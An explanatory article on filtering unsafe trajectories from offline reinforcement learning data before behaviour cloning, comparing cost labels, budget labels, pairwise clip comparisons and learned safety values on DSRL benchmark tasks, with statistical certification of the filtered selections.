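# Filtering unsafe trajectories from offline reinforcement learning data, with distribution-free guarantees

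## Logged data, cost budgets and behaviour cloning

Reinforcement learning methods train a policy, a program that chooses actions, to earn a high total reward. Usually, the policy acts, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy before it acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm must instead produce a policy using only a fixed record of past behaviour by people, older controllers or earlier policies. Some of the recorded episodes may show unwanted behaviour, such as a robot driving through a forbidden area or a car speeding. One remedy is to find and remove those episodes before training, and recent work adds statistical guarantees on how many of them remain.

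### Learning without experiments

Offline learning is most appealing where trials are dangerous or expensive. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medical treatment. The observations are a patient's symptoms and test results, and the actions are the tests and treatments a doctor can order. No clinician would let a half-trained policy practise on patients, but treatment histories already contain the observations and the physicians' choices. A trajectory is the record of one episode as a sequence of states and actions. The pool is the full set of logged trajectories before any filtering.

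An offline learner cannot explore, so if no trajectory in the pool passes through a rewarding region of the environment, the learner may have no way to discover it. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside as one that no algorithm can address, and add that they know of no useful condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy. They give more attention to a subtler problem, distributional shift. A policy must depart from the recorded behaviour to improve on it, so the learner has to estimate what would have happened had the agent acted differently, and it cannot check the estimate. Its neural networks fit the states in the pool, but the new policy will visit other states.

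The simplest safeguard is to keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. This limits the errors, but if most of the recorded trajectories cut through a hazard, the policy will tend to cut through it too. An online learner can try other actions and see whether they reduce the harm, but an offline learner cannot.

### Returns, costs and budgets

To say which trajectories are at fault, one needs a measure of harm that is separate from the reward. Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a cost function. Each transition yields a reward r and a step cost c, a number that measures harm or constraint violation. For a trajectory τ of T steps, the return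 and the episode cost are the two sums:

R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

C(τ) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

The budget b is the highest total cost allowed in an episode, and a trajectory is unsafe when C(τ) exceeds b. A trajectory that is safe under one budget can therefore be unsafe under a tighter one. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the standard learning problem as finding the policy that maximises E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ b, where E is the average over the episodes the policy produces.

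The constraint applies to average cost, so a policy can satisfy it even if many episodes exceed the budget. With a budget of 25, a policy that has a cost of 0 in four episodes out of five and 100 in the fifth meets the constraint, because its average cost is 20. Haroon and Fleming (2026) found a similar pattern in *Certified Safety Curation*, where they trained policies only on trajectories known to be within budget. On one navigation task with a budget of 25, the average cost was about 21, which meets the constraint, but the upper 90 per cent confidence limit on the share of episodes over budget was 35 per cent. Pooled over fifteen tasks, that limit was 24 per cent, although three of those tasks also had an average cost over budget.

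A policy is safe if its average cost is within budget, and a trajectory is safe if its own total cost is. A policy can also be unsafe when most of its trajectories are safe. With a budget of 25, if one episode in twenty costs 600 and the rest cost nothing, 95 per cent of the trajectories are safe but the average cost is 30. The trajectory rule doesn't account for how far an episode exceeds the budget, so episodes costing 26 and 250 count as equally unsafe.

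### Copying a mixed pool

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from a pool. It uses supervised learning to train a policy, called the clone, to copy the recorded actions. Each recorded state is an input, the action taken there is treated as the correct output, and training raises the probability that the policy assigns to that action. Training does not use the rewards or costs. If the pool contains different actions for the same state, a clone that fits the data well reproduces them in their recorded proportions.

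Haroon and Fleming analyse a simple case in which an agent walks down a corridor. At each step it can take a safe action, which costs 0, or a risky one, which costs 1. The budget is 0, so a single risky step makes the whole trajectory unsafe. The state is just the step number and does not include earlier actions. A fifth of the trajectories come from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest come from a careless walker who takes the safe action 70 per cent of the time, independently at each step. The safe action therefore makes up 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 of the records at each step, and the cloned policy takes it with probability 0.76.

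In a corridor of ten steps, about 22 per cent of the pool's trajectories contain no risky step, and nearly all of these are the expert's. The clone avoids every risky step with probability 0.76¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. At twenty steps the figures are 20 per cent for the pool and 0.4 per cent for the clone. Both have the same average cost of 0.24 per step, but the pool's safe actions are grouped together in the expert's episodes, while the clone's are spread across all its episodes. This happens because the state doesn't show whether the expert or the careless walker took the earlier steps. Discarding every trajectory with a risky step before cloning leaves only safe actions to copy, so the clone is safe in a corridor of any length. Real states contain some information about earlier steps, so cloning a mixed pool need not fail this badly.

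A clean pool does not guarantee a clean clone outside the corridor either. A small copying error can take the policy into a state that the pool does not cover, where it is likely to err again. Levine and colleagues give the classic bound, which assumes that every recorded state comes with the best possible action. If the clone errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data, its expected number of mistakes over an episode of H steps can grow as H²ε. A learner that could run its policy and obtain the right actions for the new states it met would have a bound that grows as Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, those terms are 10 and 0.1. An offline learner has only the weaker bound, so a guarantee about the share of unsafe trajectories in the training data does not by itself limit how often the clone goes over budget.

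### Where the test data come from

The standard test data for this problem is DSRL, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023. It contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, ranging from simple robots to a driving simulator. For each task, they trained policies with a range of safe reinforcement learning algorithms and gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training, so that the recorded behaviour ranges from cautious to reckless. To add variety, they also kept the policies' actions fairly random. They then merged the recordings and applied a density filter, which discards trajectories from clusters with nearly the same cost and return.

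To inspect the dataset, Liu and colleagues plot each trajectory as a point, with its total cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical. In the tasks where robots must limit their speed, the highest return at a given cost rises with cost, because robots can earn more reward by breaking the limit. This pattern is unclear in several navigation tasks because each episode starts from a random layout. Sometimes the layout leaves a straight, unobstructed path to the goal, and the resulting trajectory has a high return and no cost. Liu and colleagues call these starts "lucky". A trajectory from a lucky start passes any test of its total cost, but it may show little about how to steer round a hazard.

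Haroon and Fleming run their main experiments on fifteen of the 38 tasks. The fifteen belong to four families from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated environments (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The budgets below are those Haroon and Fleming use, and the other figures are from Liu and colleagues.

| Family | What earns reward | What incurs cost | Budget | Steps per episode | Trajectories per pool |
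|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Moving forward, the faster the better | Speed beyond a limit | 20 | 1,000 | 1,686 to 2,729 |
| Goal | Reaching a target, which then moves to a new random place | Entering hazard areas or touching obstacles | 25 | 1,000 | 1,671 to 4,105 |
| Button | Touching whichever button is currently highlighted | Entering hazard areas or touching obstacles | 25 | 1,000 | 2,268 to 3,755 |
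| Circle | Moving along a circular track | Crossing a wall to leave the safe area | 25 | 500 | 895 to 1,098 |

The velocity tasks use five simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant, Hopper and Swimmer. The other families use either a simple robot, Point, or a wheeled one, Car, at two levels of difficulty. PointGoal2, for example, is the Point robot on the second level of the Goal task. The fifteen tasks include Circle only for Point. In the Circle tasks, part of the rewarded track lies outside the walls, so even the best safe path cannot follow all of it.

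In the pools that Haroon and Fleming use, between 9 and 52 per cent of the trajectories are within budget. This share, the safe fraction, depends heavily on how Liu and colleagues built the data and on the chosen budget. The density filter thins out common behaviour, so a pool does not reflect how often the trained policies behaved in a given way. Real logs may look different. A warehouse fleet might go over budget in one episode out of five hundred, and a log from a single cautious operator might have no variety. Liu and colleagues supply further filters that imitate some of these conditions, for instance by deleting low-cost, high-return trajectories to leave a "tempting" dataset, and they ask other researchers to contribute real-world data. DSRL also includes a step cost for every transition. Outside a simulator, somebody has to write the cost function that produces those numbers, which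 Haroon and Fleming regard as the hard part.

### Filtering before cloning

When every step has a recorded cost, the obvious method is to add up each trajectory's costs, drop the trajectories over budget and clone the rest. Liu and colleagues include this method as a baseline. On the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, cloning the whole pool gave an average cost of about three times the limit, and cloning only the safe trajectories reduced it to three quarters of the limit. Normalised reward also fell, from 0.46 to 0.34. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) still uses this filter, deleting every over-budget trajectory before training a transformer on the rest. Its policies meet the constraint on 35 of the 38 tasks, but the method also rewrites the cost signal that the model receives, so the result can't be attributed to the filter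 alone.

The idea of filtering first comes from work on reward, whose history Haroon and Fleming sketch. Percentile cloning ranks trajectories by return and copies only the best, say the top tenth. BAIL (2020) selects single transitions whose returns lie near an upper envelope, which is roughly the best return attainable from each state, as estimated from the data. Advantage-weighted regression and critic-regularised regression estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the usual choice in that state, and give better actions more weight in cloning. In advantage-weighted regression the weight is exp(A/β), where A is the advantage and a smaller β strengthens the preference for better actions.

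None of these methods handles a safety constraint, and in all of them, as Haroon and Fleming point out, someone sets the cut-off by hand. This is tolerable when filtering for reward, because a poor cut-off produces a policy that performs badly and the developer can try another. When the concern is safety, each trial risks the harm that offline learning is meant to avoid. Filtering for reward does not make the policy safe either. Cost and return are positively correlated on all fifteen tasks, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.89, and when Haroon and Fleming kept only the trajectories with the highest returns, the cloned policy exceeded the cost budget on every task.

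Their own procedure keeps the filter-then-clone design. It replaces the full record of costs with two weaker kinds of judgment, and the hand-set cut-off with one that a small labelled sample has to justify. The steps run in this order:

1. Get judgments. A labeller looks at pairs of short clips and says which is safer. Later, once the scores are fixed, the labeller also says of 200 trajectories, drawn at random from the pool, whether each went over its budget. In the published experiments the simulator's cost function plays the labeller.
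2. Score the trajectories. A safety value, which is a function learned from the clip comparisons, gives every state a number, and a trajectory's score is the average over its states.
3. Choose how much to keep. A ranking leaves open where to cut. A generous cut lets in more unsafe trajectories, and a severe one can leave the clone too little to copy.
4. Certify or refuse. A statistical test on the 200 answers either certifies a cut-off, which limits the share of unsafe trajectories among those kept, or reports that it can certify none. After a refusal the procedure still returns a cautious selection, marked as uncertified.
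5. Clone the selection.
6. Test the clone. The certificate covers the training data only, so Haroon and Fleming run each finished policy for 100 episodes and measure its reward and cost.

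## Deciding what to ask the labeller

The pipeline starts from a labeller's judgments about which behaviour is harmful. The kind of judgment determines how much work the labeller has to do, whether a person could do it without first writing a cost function, and whether the filtered data can be certified.

### A cost for every step or a label for every trajectory

A simulator can easily compute the cost of each step because it stores the position and speed of every object. But many applications have no simple rule for measuring harm. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) gives surgical robotics and toxic language from chatbots as examples.

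Many methods for offline safe reinforcement learning assume that every step is labelled with a cost. Haroon and Fleming trained three of them on their fifteen tasks. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that chooses actions to match a target cost. CPQ estimates the future reward and cost of each action and penalises actions whose cost is too high. COptiDICE reweights the recorded transitions to resemble those of a good policy that stays within budget. With the cost limit set at the budget, CDT met the average-cost constraint on five tasks and COptiDICE on two. CPQ met it on four, but its policy earned little or no reward on three of those. Picking the safest cost target for each task raised CDT's total to seven.

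BC-Safe, the baseline from Liu and colleagues, clones only the trajectories within budget. It needs one label per trajectory, a yes-or-no judgment of whether the episode exceeded its budget, and the resulting policies met the constraint on twelve of the fifteen tasks. Step costs may still be useful, because BC-Safe differs from the other three methods in both its training method and the information it uses, and CDT earned more reward than Haroon and Fleming's own filter on every task where CDT was safe.

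A budget label is also crude. Under a budget of 25, an episode with a cost of 24 gets the same label as one with a cost of zero, and the clone copies both. If an operator tightens the budget to 10, someone has to relabel every episode that passed.

Shorter pieces of behaviour take less time to judge. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) replaces the step costs with yes-or-no safety labels for pieces of behaviour, and the rewards with pairwise preferences. But such labels do not determine whether a whole episode is safe. Suppose every 30-step clip of a 1,000-step episode contains one unit of cost. A labeller might reasonably label each clip safe, yet the episode's total cost is about 33.

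In a segment comparison, the labeller picks the safer of two clips, without having to give a number or apply a threshold. Many comparisons together can also separate an episode with no unsafe behaviour from one that barely passes, which a budget label cannot do. BC-Safe and a comparison-based filter both met the constraint on eleven tasks, and the policies cloned from the comparison-filtered data had the lower average cost on nine of them.

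However, comparisons don't show where the budget lies. A labeller could rank an entire pool correctly without revealing whether a tenth or half of it is safe. Haroon and Fleming tested a cut-off based on comparisons alone. They scored the trajectories that had supplied the less safe clip in each held-out pair, and set the cut-off above nine tenths of those scores. The resulting clones met the constraint on only four of the fifteen tasks, so the full procedure uses budget labels as well.

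### Inferring a cost from bad examples

Many organisations have records of things going wrong even if they have never defined a cost function. Burnwal and colleagues mention vehicle accidents and chatbot replies that users have reported. Their SafeMIL method starts from a small set of trajectories marked as undesirable and a larger unlabelled set. The marked trajectories earn a high return but break the constraint. The unlabelled set contains some trajectories like them, so a classifier that treated every unlabelled trajectory as good would learn from many mislabelled examples.

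SafeMIL compares groups instead. It borrows from multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a bag of examples and not to any single one. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw K trajectories from the marked set to form one bag, and K from the unlabelled set to form another.
2. Use a neural network to give each state and action an estimated cost ĉ(s, a) between 0 and 1.
3. Score each bag B by the average estimated cost of its trajectories, where the discount factor γ, set to 0.99, gives later steps slightly less weight:

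   Score(B) = (1/K) Σ_τ Σ_t γᵗ ĉ(s_t, a_t)

4. Adjust the network so that the marked bag gets the higher score.

If a share p of the unlabelled trajectories is good, a bag of K unlabelled trajectories contains at least one good one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.05, this probability is 5 per cent for a single trajectory and 99.9 per cent for a bag of 128, the size used in the main tests. Burnwal and colleagues' proof assumes all the bad trajectories have similar costs, so one good trajectory is enough to bring the bag's average cost below that of the marked bag. Real costs vary, and one good trajectory among 128 barely changes the average, so in practice the method relies on the unlabelled set being safer on average than the marked set.

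Finally, SafeMIL trains a policy by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled set, weighting each trajectory by exp(−Ĉ/β), where Ĉ is its estimated total cost and β sets how sharply the weight falls as the cost rises. This is a soft version of filtering. To save computation, the bags contain clips of five or ten steps instead of whole trajectories.

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six DSRL tasks, each with 50 marked and 200 unlabelled trajectories. They compared it with cloning the whole unlabelled set and with three other methods that learn from the same two sets. The table shows each policy's average cost minus that of a reference policy, which they trained with COptiDICE on the true rewards and costs.

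| Task | Cloning everything | Best of the three other methods | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| PointButton1 | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |

SafeMIL is clearly ahead on the three velocity tasks and on PointGoal1. On PointButton1 it does no better than cloning every trajectory, and on PointCircle2 a method that learns from single pairs of trajectories is much safer. These figures rank the methods but don't show whether any policy met a budget. When Haroon and Fleming trained COptiDICE on the full pools for these six tasks, it exceeded the budget on all of them, by factors between 1.4 and nearly 12. The reference policies in the SafeMIL tests came from different data and may have been safer.

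The data also made the problem easier, because Burnwal and colleagues took the marked trajectories from the quarter with the highest true cost and the good ones from the quarter with the lowest, leaving out the middle half. On Ant, the two groups had average costs of 221 and 16.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) drops this restriction. Its unlabelled set contains every trajectory with more than half the maximum reward, whatever its cost. The marked set is 50 random trajectories from the top 30 per cent of cost that pass the same reward test. OSIL's cost model maps each state and action to a vector, and then maps the vector to a cost between 0 and 1. Training pulls together vectors from the same five-step clip, since neighbouring moments tend to be alike. It also pushes the estimated cost of a marked clip above that of an unlabelled one. This ordering is right for most pairs but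 wrong for some, because the unlabelled set also contains costly trajectories.

OSIL doesn't filter or reweight the trajectories. It trains a further network, Q, to estimate the total future cost of an action, and then finds the policy π that minimises

−E[log π(a|s)] + λ E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))]

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning on the unlabelled set. The second penalises the policy's expected cost from the starting state s₀, and its weight λ grows when the policy's actions have a higher cost than the recorded ones. The formula has no reward term. Burnwal and colleagues assume the recorded behaviour earns a high return, and prove a bound on how much return a policy can lose by departing from it.

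On the same six tasks, OSIL's average cost was nearly 2.8 times better than the best competing method's, relative to a CDT policy trained with the true costs. Burnwal and colleagues also ran OSIL with the simulator's true costs in place of the learned ones. The results were almost identical on the velocity tasks. On PointCircle2 the true costs gave a better policy, while on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 the learned costs gave low-cost policies that earned less reward.

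In further tests on PointCircle2, safety declined gradually as the marked set shrank from 50 trajectories to 5, and as the share of wrongly marked trajectories rose from zero to a half. OSIL still beat the alternatives at every size, and with a fifth of the marks wrong. But when the marked set also contained trajectories with low reward, neither OSIL nor any competing method learned a safe policy on PointCircle2 or PointGoal1. An agent can get low reward in many ways, such as standing still or driving in circles, and 50 examples cannot cover them all. This matters for incident reports because an accident often ends a task early, which leaves a low return.

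Marked trajectories are also of limited use for certification. People report incidents because they are bad, so the reports are not a random sample of the pool and can't be used to estimate how much of it is unsafe. The reports also don't refer to a budget. Someone who ranks a pool with SafeMIL or OSIL would still need another kind of label to decide where to set the cutoff.

### Training a filter on a few budget labels

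The alternative that takes the least effort is to collect budget labels for a random sample of trajectories and train a classifier on them. Haroon and Fleming tested this with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels per task. They gave every state its trajectory's label and trained the classifier to predict that label from the state. They then averaged the predictions over each trajectory's states and kept the same share of each pool as the comparison-based filter did, so that only the source of the scores differed.

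The clones met the constraint on 11, 12, 11 and 13 of the 15 tasks respectively. The full procedure, which uses 1,000 comparisons and 200 budget labels, met it on 12. A few dozen labels therefore gave similar results on this benchmark. The number of labelled states seems to explain little of this. Labelling 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps yields about 200,000 labelled states. When Haroon and Fleming cut the number of states a hundredfold, the average contamination of the selections (the share of unsafe trajectories in them) rose only from 29 to 35 per cent, and the number of tasks within budget fell from 11 to 10.

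They conclude that a few features of the state are enough to separate safe from unsafe trajectories in these environments. That is plausible for tasks where harm depends on speed or distance from a hazard, but the result may not carry over to cases where harm depends on something subtler, such as a patient's later recovery.

Results for individual tasks varied more than the totals. Swimmer's average cost was 28, 174, 21 and 82 as the number of labels grew, always above its budget of 20. PointButton2 and PointCircle2 passed at some label counts and failed at others. The sets of tasks that passed with different independent samples of labelled trajectories had an average overlap of 0.85, where 1 means that exactly the same tasks passed. With 100 labels, the overlap was as low as 0.61. The comparison-based method was no steadier, with an overlap of 0.85 between training runs.

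Haroon and Fleming also tested whether the classifier learns more from a number than from a yes or no. They kept the same 200 trajectories and replaced each label with the episode's total cost. The selections became slightly worse, with more unsafe trajectories on eleven of the fifteen tasks and an average increase of 2.4 percentage points. The clones met the constraint on twelve tasks instead of eleven, gaining Hopper and Swimmer but losing HalfCheetah. A difference of one task is well within the variation between samples. The selections may be worse because a model fitted to total costs is trained to distinguish a cost of 100 from one of 300, which is irrelevant when the budget is 25. The test used only one number per episode, so it doesn't settle whether step-by-step costs would improve the filter.

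### Why training labels cannot also certify

A certificate needs a reliable estimate of how many unsafe trajectories a selection contains, and the labels used to train the classifier cannot provide one. Suppose a large network memorises all 200 labels and ranks every safe trajectory in the sample above every unsafe one. The labelled trajectories at the top of the ranking are then all safe, but the rest of the selection might be 40 per cent unsafe, because the network was not trained on those trajectories. The statistical test that Haroon and Fleming use therefore requires the scores to be fixed before the labelled sample is drawn.

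One solution is to split the sample. Haroon and Fleming trained the classifier on 100 labelled trajectories and kept the other 100 for testing. The second hundred is a random sample of the pool without the training trajectories, so they applied the certificate to that part of the pool. They then added back the training trajectories that the labeller had judged safe, which can only lower the contamination.

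This approach certified a selection in 9 per cent of runs, against 11 per cent for the comparison-based procedure, a difference of one run given three runs on each of the fifteen tasks. The clones from both were equally safe. The split approach succeeded on Walker2d and PointCircle1, while the comparison-based procedure succeeded on HalfCheetah, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. With twice as many labels to split, the split approach's certification rate rose to 24 per cent.

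In Haroon and Fleming's design, using comparisons leaves all 200 budget labels free for the test, which they present as the main benefit. The split results weaken this argument, because an extra 200 budget labels for training led to more certificates than 1,000 comparisons did. Comparisons make more sense when a person can judge short clips easily but finds whole episodes tedious or hard to assess.

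### The full price

Haroon and Fleming say their procedure needs 200 yes-or-no answers, while other methods need a cost value for every transition. The procedure's scores also depend on 1,000 comparisons, so it needs 1,200 judgments per task in total. The table compares this requirement with those of the other methods they tested.

| What the labeller supplies | Judgments per task | Method | Tasks within budget, of 15 |
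|---|---|---|---|
| A cost for every step | About 0.4 to 4.1 million | CDT, CPQ, COptiDICE | 5, 4 and 2 |
| A budget label for every trajectory | 895 to 4,105 | BC-Safe | 12 |
| Budget labels for a sample | 50 to 400 | Classifier | 11 to 13 |
| 1,000 comparisons and 200 budget labels | 1,200 | Full procedure | 12 |

For the two PointCircle pools, which have about 900 and 1,100 trajectories, labelling every trajectory would take fewer judgments than the procedure does. But the judgments differ in length. Each comparison uses two 30-step clips, so 1,000 comparisons cover 60,000 steps. On a task with 1,000-step episodes, the 200 budget labels cover 200,000 steps, while labelling a full pool of 4,000 trajectories would cover four million. The savings are therefore large for big pools and modest for small ones.

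A budget label can also be hard to give. To decide whether the total cost of a 1,000-step episode exceeded 25, a person would have to keep something like a running tally, which requires a rule for what counts. The judgment is easier if the budget is zero and the person only has to decide whether a collision happened.

The largest hidden requirement is the cost function Haroon and Fleming needed to choose the clips. According to their list of settings, they drew each pair from trajectories in the bottom and top quarters of true episode cost, then used the simulator to find which clip had the lower cost, skipping ties. Anyone who could sort the pool this way would already know every episode's total cost, and could run BC-Safe without asking for any comparisons.

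Skipping ties matters too, because harm is often concentrated in a few moments. For example, if a 1,000-step episode has a cost of 40 from four separate ten-step visits to a hazard, a random 30-step clip overlaps any of these visits only about 16 per cent of the time. If the other clip comes from a cost-free episode, about five pairs in six are ties, which a human labeller would have to watch before setting aside.

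The choice of clips does not affect the certificate's validity, which depends only on how the 200 budget-labelled trajectories were drawn. However, the result of twelve safe tasks came from comparisons picked to be informative, and random ones might produce poorer scores and fewer certificates. The classifier trained on budget labels did nearly as well with trajectories drawn at random, which is some reassurance. A user might also take one clip of each pair from an incident report and the other from ordinary operation, although Haroon and Fleming did not test this.

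### Mistakes in the comparisons

The simulator's answers contain no mistakes, so Haroon and Fleming added some to the comparisons and measured the filter's precision, which is the share of kept trajectories that are safe. They also measured how often the procedure issued a false certificate, meaning one for a selection with more unsafe trajectories than the target allows. The procedure is meant to keep the rate of false certificates at or below 10 per cent.

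In the simplest test, Haroon and Fleming reversed a random share of the comparisons. With 30 per cent reversed, precision fell by 5 to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and by 38 points on Swimmer. The rate of false certificates reached 10 per cent once, on PointGoal1, but never exceeded it. On Walker2d, reversing 5 per cent of the comparisons raised precision from 83.4 to 85.5 per cent, and the share of labelled samples that led to a certificate rose from 46 to 77 per cent. They suggest that the reversals corrected some unreliable scores at the very top of the ranking.

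People are more likely to err when two clips are close in cost. To imitate this, Haroon and Fleming made the chance of a correct answer depend on the difference in cost between the clips. A difference of 1 gave a 58 per cent chance, and a difference of 10 gave 97 per cent. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the answers were wrong. Precision changed by at most 2 points on the navigation tasks but fell by 33 on Swimmer. False certificates stayed at or below 8 per cent. Because the clips came from opposite ends of the cost range, close pairs were probably rarer than in a random set, and a human labeller might make more errors.

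With only 100 comparison pairs, precision fell by at most 12 points, with the largest drop on Hopper. Haroon and Fleming describe this as halving the number of pairs, but their main experiments used 1,000, so it is unclear how large a reduction they tested.

In both noise tests, the errors on different pairs were independent, but a person may make the same mistake repeatedly, such as judging slow movement as safe even when the robot is inside a hazard area. More comparisons would not average out this bias, and the scores would reflect it. The budget labels could still reveal a bad ranking if the labeller did not make the same mistake when giving them.

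## Scoring trajectories with a learned safety value

Ranking a pool requires turning the labeller's answers about clips into one number per trajectory. Haroon and Fleming train a neural network, the safety value, that maps a single state s to a number V(s). The labeller never gives such numbers, so they train the network to produce values that make the labeller's answers likely.

### From answers to state values

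The link between answers and values is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a strength and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Here the items are clips of H = 30 states, and a clip's strength is the sum of its state values:

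S(A) = V(a₁) + V(a₂) + … + V(a_H)

The model's probability that clip A is safer than clip B is

P(A safer than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(B) − S(A)))

If the two sums are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's sum is higher by 1, and to 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. The loss for one pair is −log P, where P is the model's probability for the answer the labeller gave. This loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

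Suppose a robot avoids a hazard in clip A and drifts towards it in clip B, and each clip has three states. The network currently gives A's states the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and B's states 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1. The sums are 2.0 and 1.0, so the model's probability that A is safer is 73 per cent. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31.

To reduce the loss, training raises the values in A and lowers those in B. Only the sums enter the formula, so a small change in any of the six values changes the loss by 0.27 times as much. B's third state therefore gets no more of the correction than its first, even though it is next to the hazard, and the label doesn't show which moment made one clip safer than the other.

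### Why single states stay uncertain

Many sets of state values fit the same answer equally well. For example, all three values in clip A are different in the second row of this table, but their sum is the same.

| | First state | Second state | Third state | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A, original values | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Clip A, altered values | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 | −1.5 |
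| Clip B | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | −0.1 |

The probability is still 73 per cent and the loss is still 0.31, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer either version of A. But A's third state is fairly safe in the original version and the most dangerous of all in the altered one. Ranking the clips by their means puts A first in both versions, while ranking them by their worst state puts A last in the altered version.

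More comparisons can narrow the choice. If A's third state also appeared in a clip with different neighbours, a second answer would add a different constraint on its value. This seldom happens with 1,000 pairs. On the five velocity and four Goal tasks, Haroon and Fleming found that the clips cover only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of the states in each pool, and that a covered state appears in about one clip. The values of the uncovered states depend on how the network generalises.

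Shorter clips didn't help, even though they tie each answer to fewer states. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the procedure on these nine tasks, the clones met the constraint on seven tasks with 10-step clips and on eight with either 30-step or 50-step clips. Shorter clips cover less of the pool for a given number of pairs, which may have outweighed any benefit.

The values have no natural zero either. All clips are the same length, so adding 5 to the value of every state leaves the loss unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same network.

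### Averaging over a trajectory

The score of a trajectory τ with T states is

g(τ) = (V̄(s₁) + V̄(s₂) + … + V̄(s_T)) / T

where V̄(s) is the average value that an ensemble of three networks gives to state s. If the errors in 1,000 state values were independent, the error in their mean would be about 32 times smaller than the error in a single value. Neighbouring states are similar, so their errors tend to be similar too, and the real improvement is smaller. Averaging also can't remove an error that runs through a whole trajectory, such as a network's habit of overrating one part of the map. The comparisons therefore don't fully determine a trajectory's mean, but the mean is much less sensitive than single values to the kind of change in the table.

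Haroon and Fleming plot the values along one unsafe trajectory, which has a cost of 40 against a budget of 20. Individual values jump by several units, but their rolling mean changes smoothly during the periods when costs occur.

The values also fall before a violation. Haroon and Fleming grouped states by the number of steps until the next violation, and on all nine tasks the average value dropped by two to four standard deviations between the most distant group and the last moments before the violation. The decline was uneven, and some groups averaged up to 0.9 standard deviations higher than the preceding group. Part of the early drop probably occurs because the loss spreads its corrections across a clip, which often includes the states leading up to a violation, so training lowers their values too.

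On four of the five velocity tasks, the input that most influenced the value was the one that defines the cost. On PointGoal1, the correlation between a state's value and its distance from the nearest hazard was 0.43, 0.44 and 0.20 in three random layouts. When Haroon and Fleming set the robot's velocity to zero in the same states, the correlations fell to 0.09, 0.27 and 0.15, so the value depends on the robot's velocity as well as its position.

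### What the ensemble adds

The three networks have the same design and are trained on the same comparisons, differing only in their random starting weights. Averaging them barely improves the filter. On each of the nine tasks, the average precision of the three individual networks was within 0.006 of the ensemble's. But individual networks varied by up to 0.075, so a user who trains only one could get a noticeably worse filter.

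Haroon and Fleming keep the ensemble mainly as a diagnostic, because disagreement shows where the values are unreliable. They scored the same 5,000 transitions per task with values from different training runs. The rank correlation between runs was high, from 0.79 to 0.99, but the runs agreed much less on which transitions were in the safest 1 per cent. The overlap between those sets was only 0.39 to 0.92, where 1 means identical sets.

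A control experiment suggests that the networks disagree only partly because comparisons leave the scores of single states undetermined. Haroon and Fleming also trained networks to predict future cost from the simulator's true step costs. On all nine tasks, these networks agreed with one another less than the comparison-trained ones did, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.82. Predicting future cost is a different problem, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Still, full cost labels did not make step-level scores consistent, and ordinary variation between training runs may account for much of the disagreement.

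Agreement between runs is also a poor guide to the safety of the clone. Swimmer had the highest agreement of the nine tasks, and its learned value ordered 99.6 per cent of the held-out clip pairs correctly. Yet the clone from the full procedure had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20, the worst result of the nine. The clones for PointGoal2, which had the lowest agreement, and CarGoal2, which had the lowest accuracy on held-out pairs (80 per cent), both stayed within their budget of 25. A developer can use disagreement between runs to judge how far to trust single values, but not whether a policy is safe to run.

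### Mean, minimum or tenth percentile

Harm often happens in a few moments, so scoring a trajectory by its worst state might seem better than scoring it by its average. Haroon and Fleming tested this on the nine tasks, along with a compromise that uses the tenth percentile, the value that a tenth of the trajectory's states fall below. They wrote down their predictions before testing.

| Score | Tasks within budget, of 9 | HalfCheetah cost (budget 20) | Hopper cost (budget 20) | Swimmer cost (budget 20) |
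|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 1 | 33 | 15 |
| Tenth percentile | 8 | 9 | 20 | 32 |
| Minimum | 4 | 454 | 126 | 40 |

The minimum did badly, as Haroon and Fleming predicted. It depends on one state out of a thousand, and that state's low value may be a network error rather than a real danger. The tenth percentile depends on many more states and did as well as the mean overall. It brought Hopper just within budget, as they had also predicted, but pushed Swimmer over budget. These results are averages over a few training runs that varied widely on both tasks, so they don't establish that either the tenth percentile or the mean is better.

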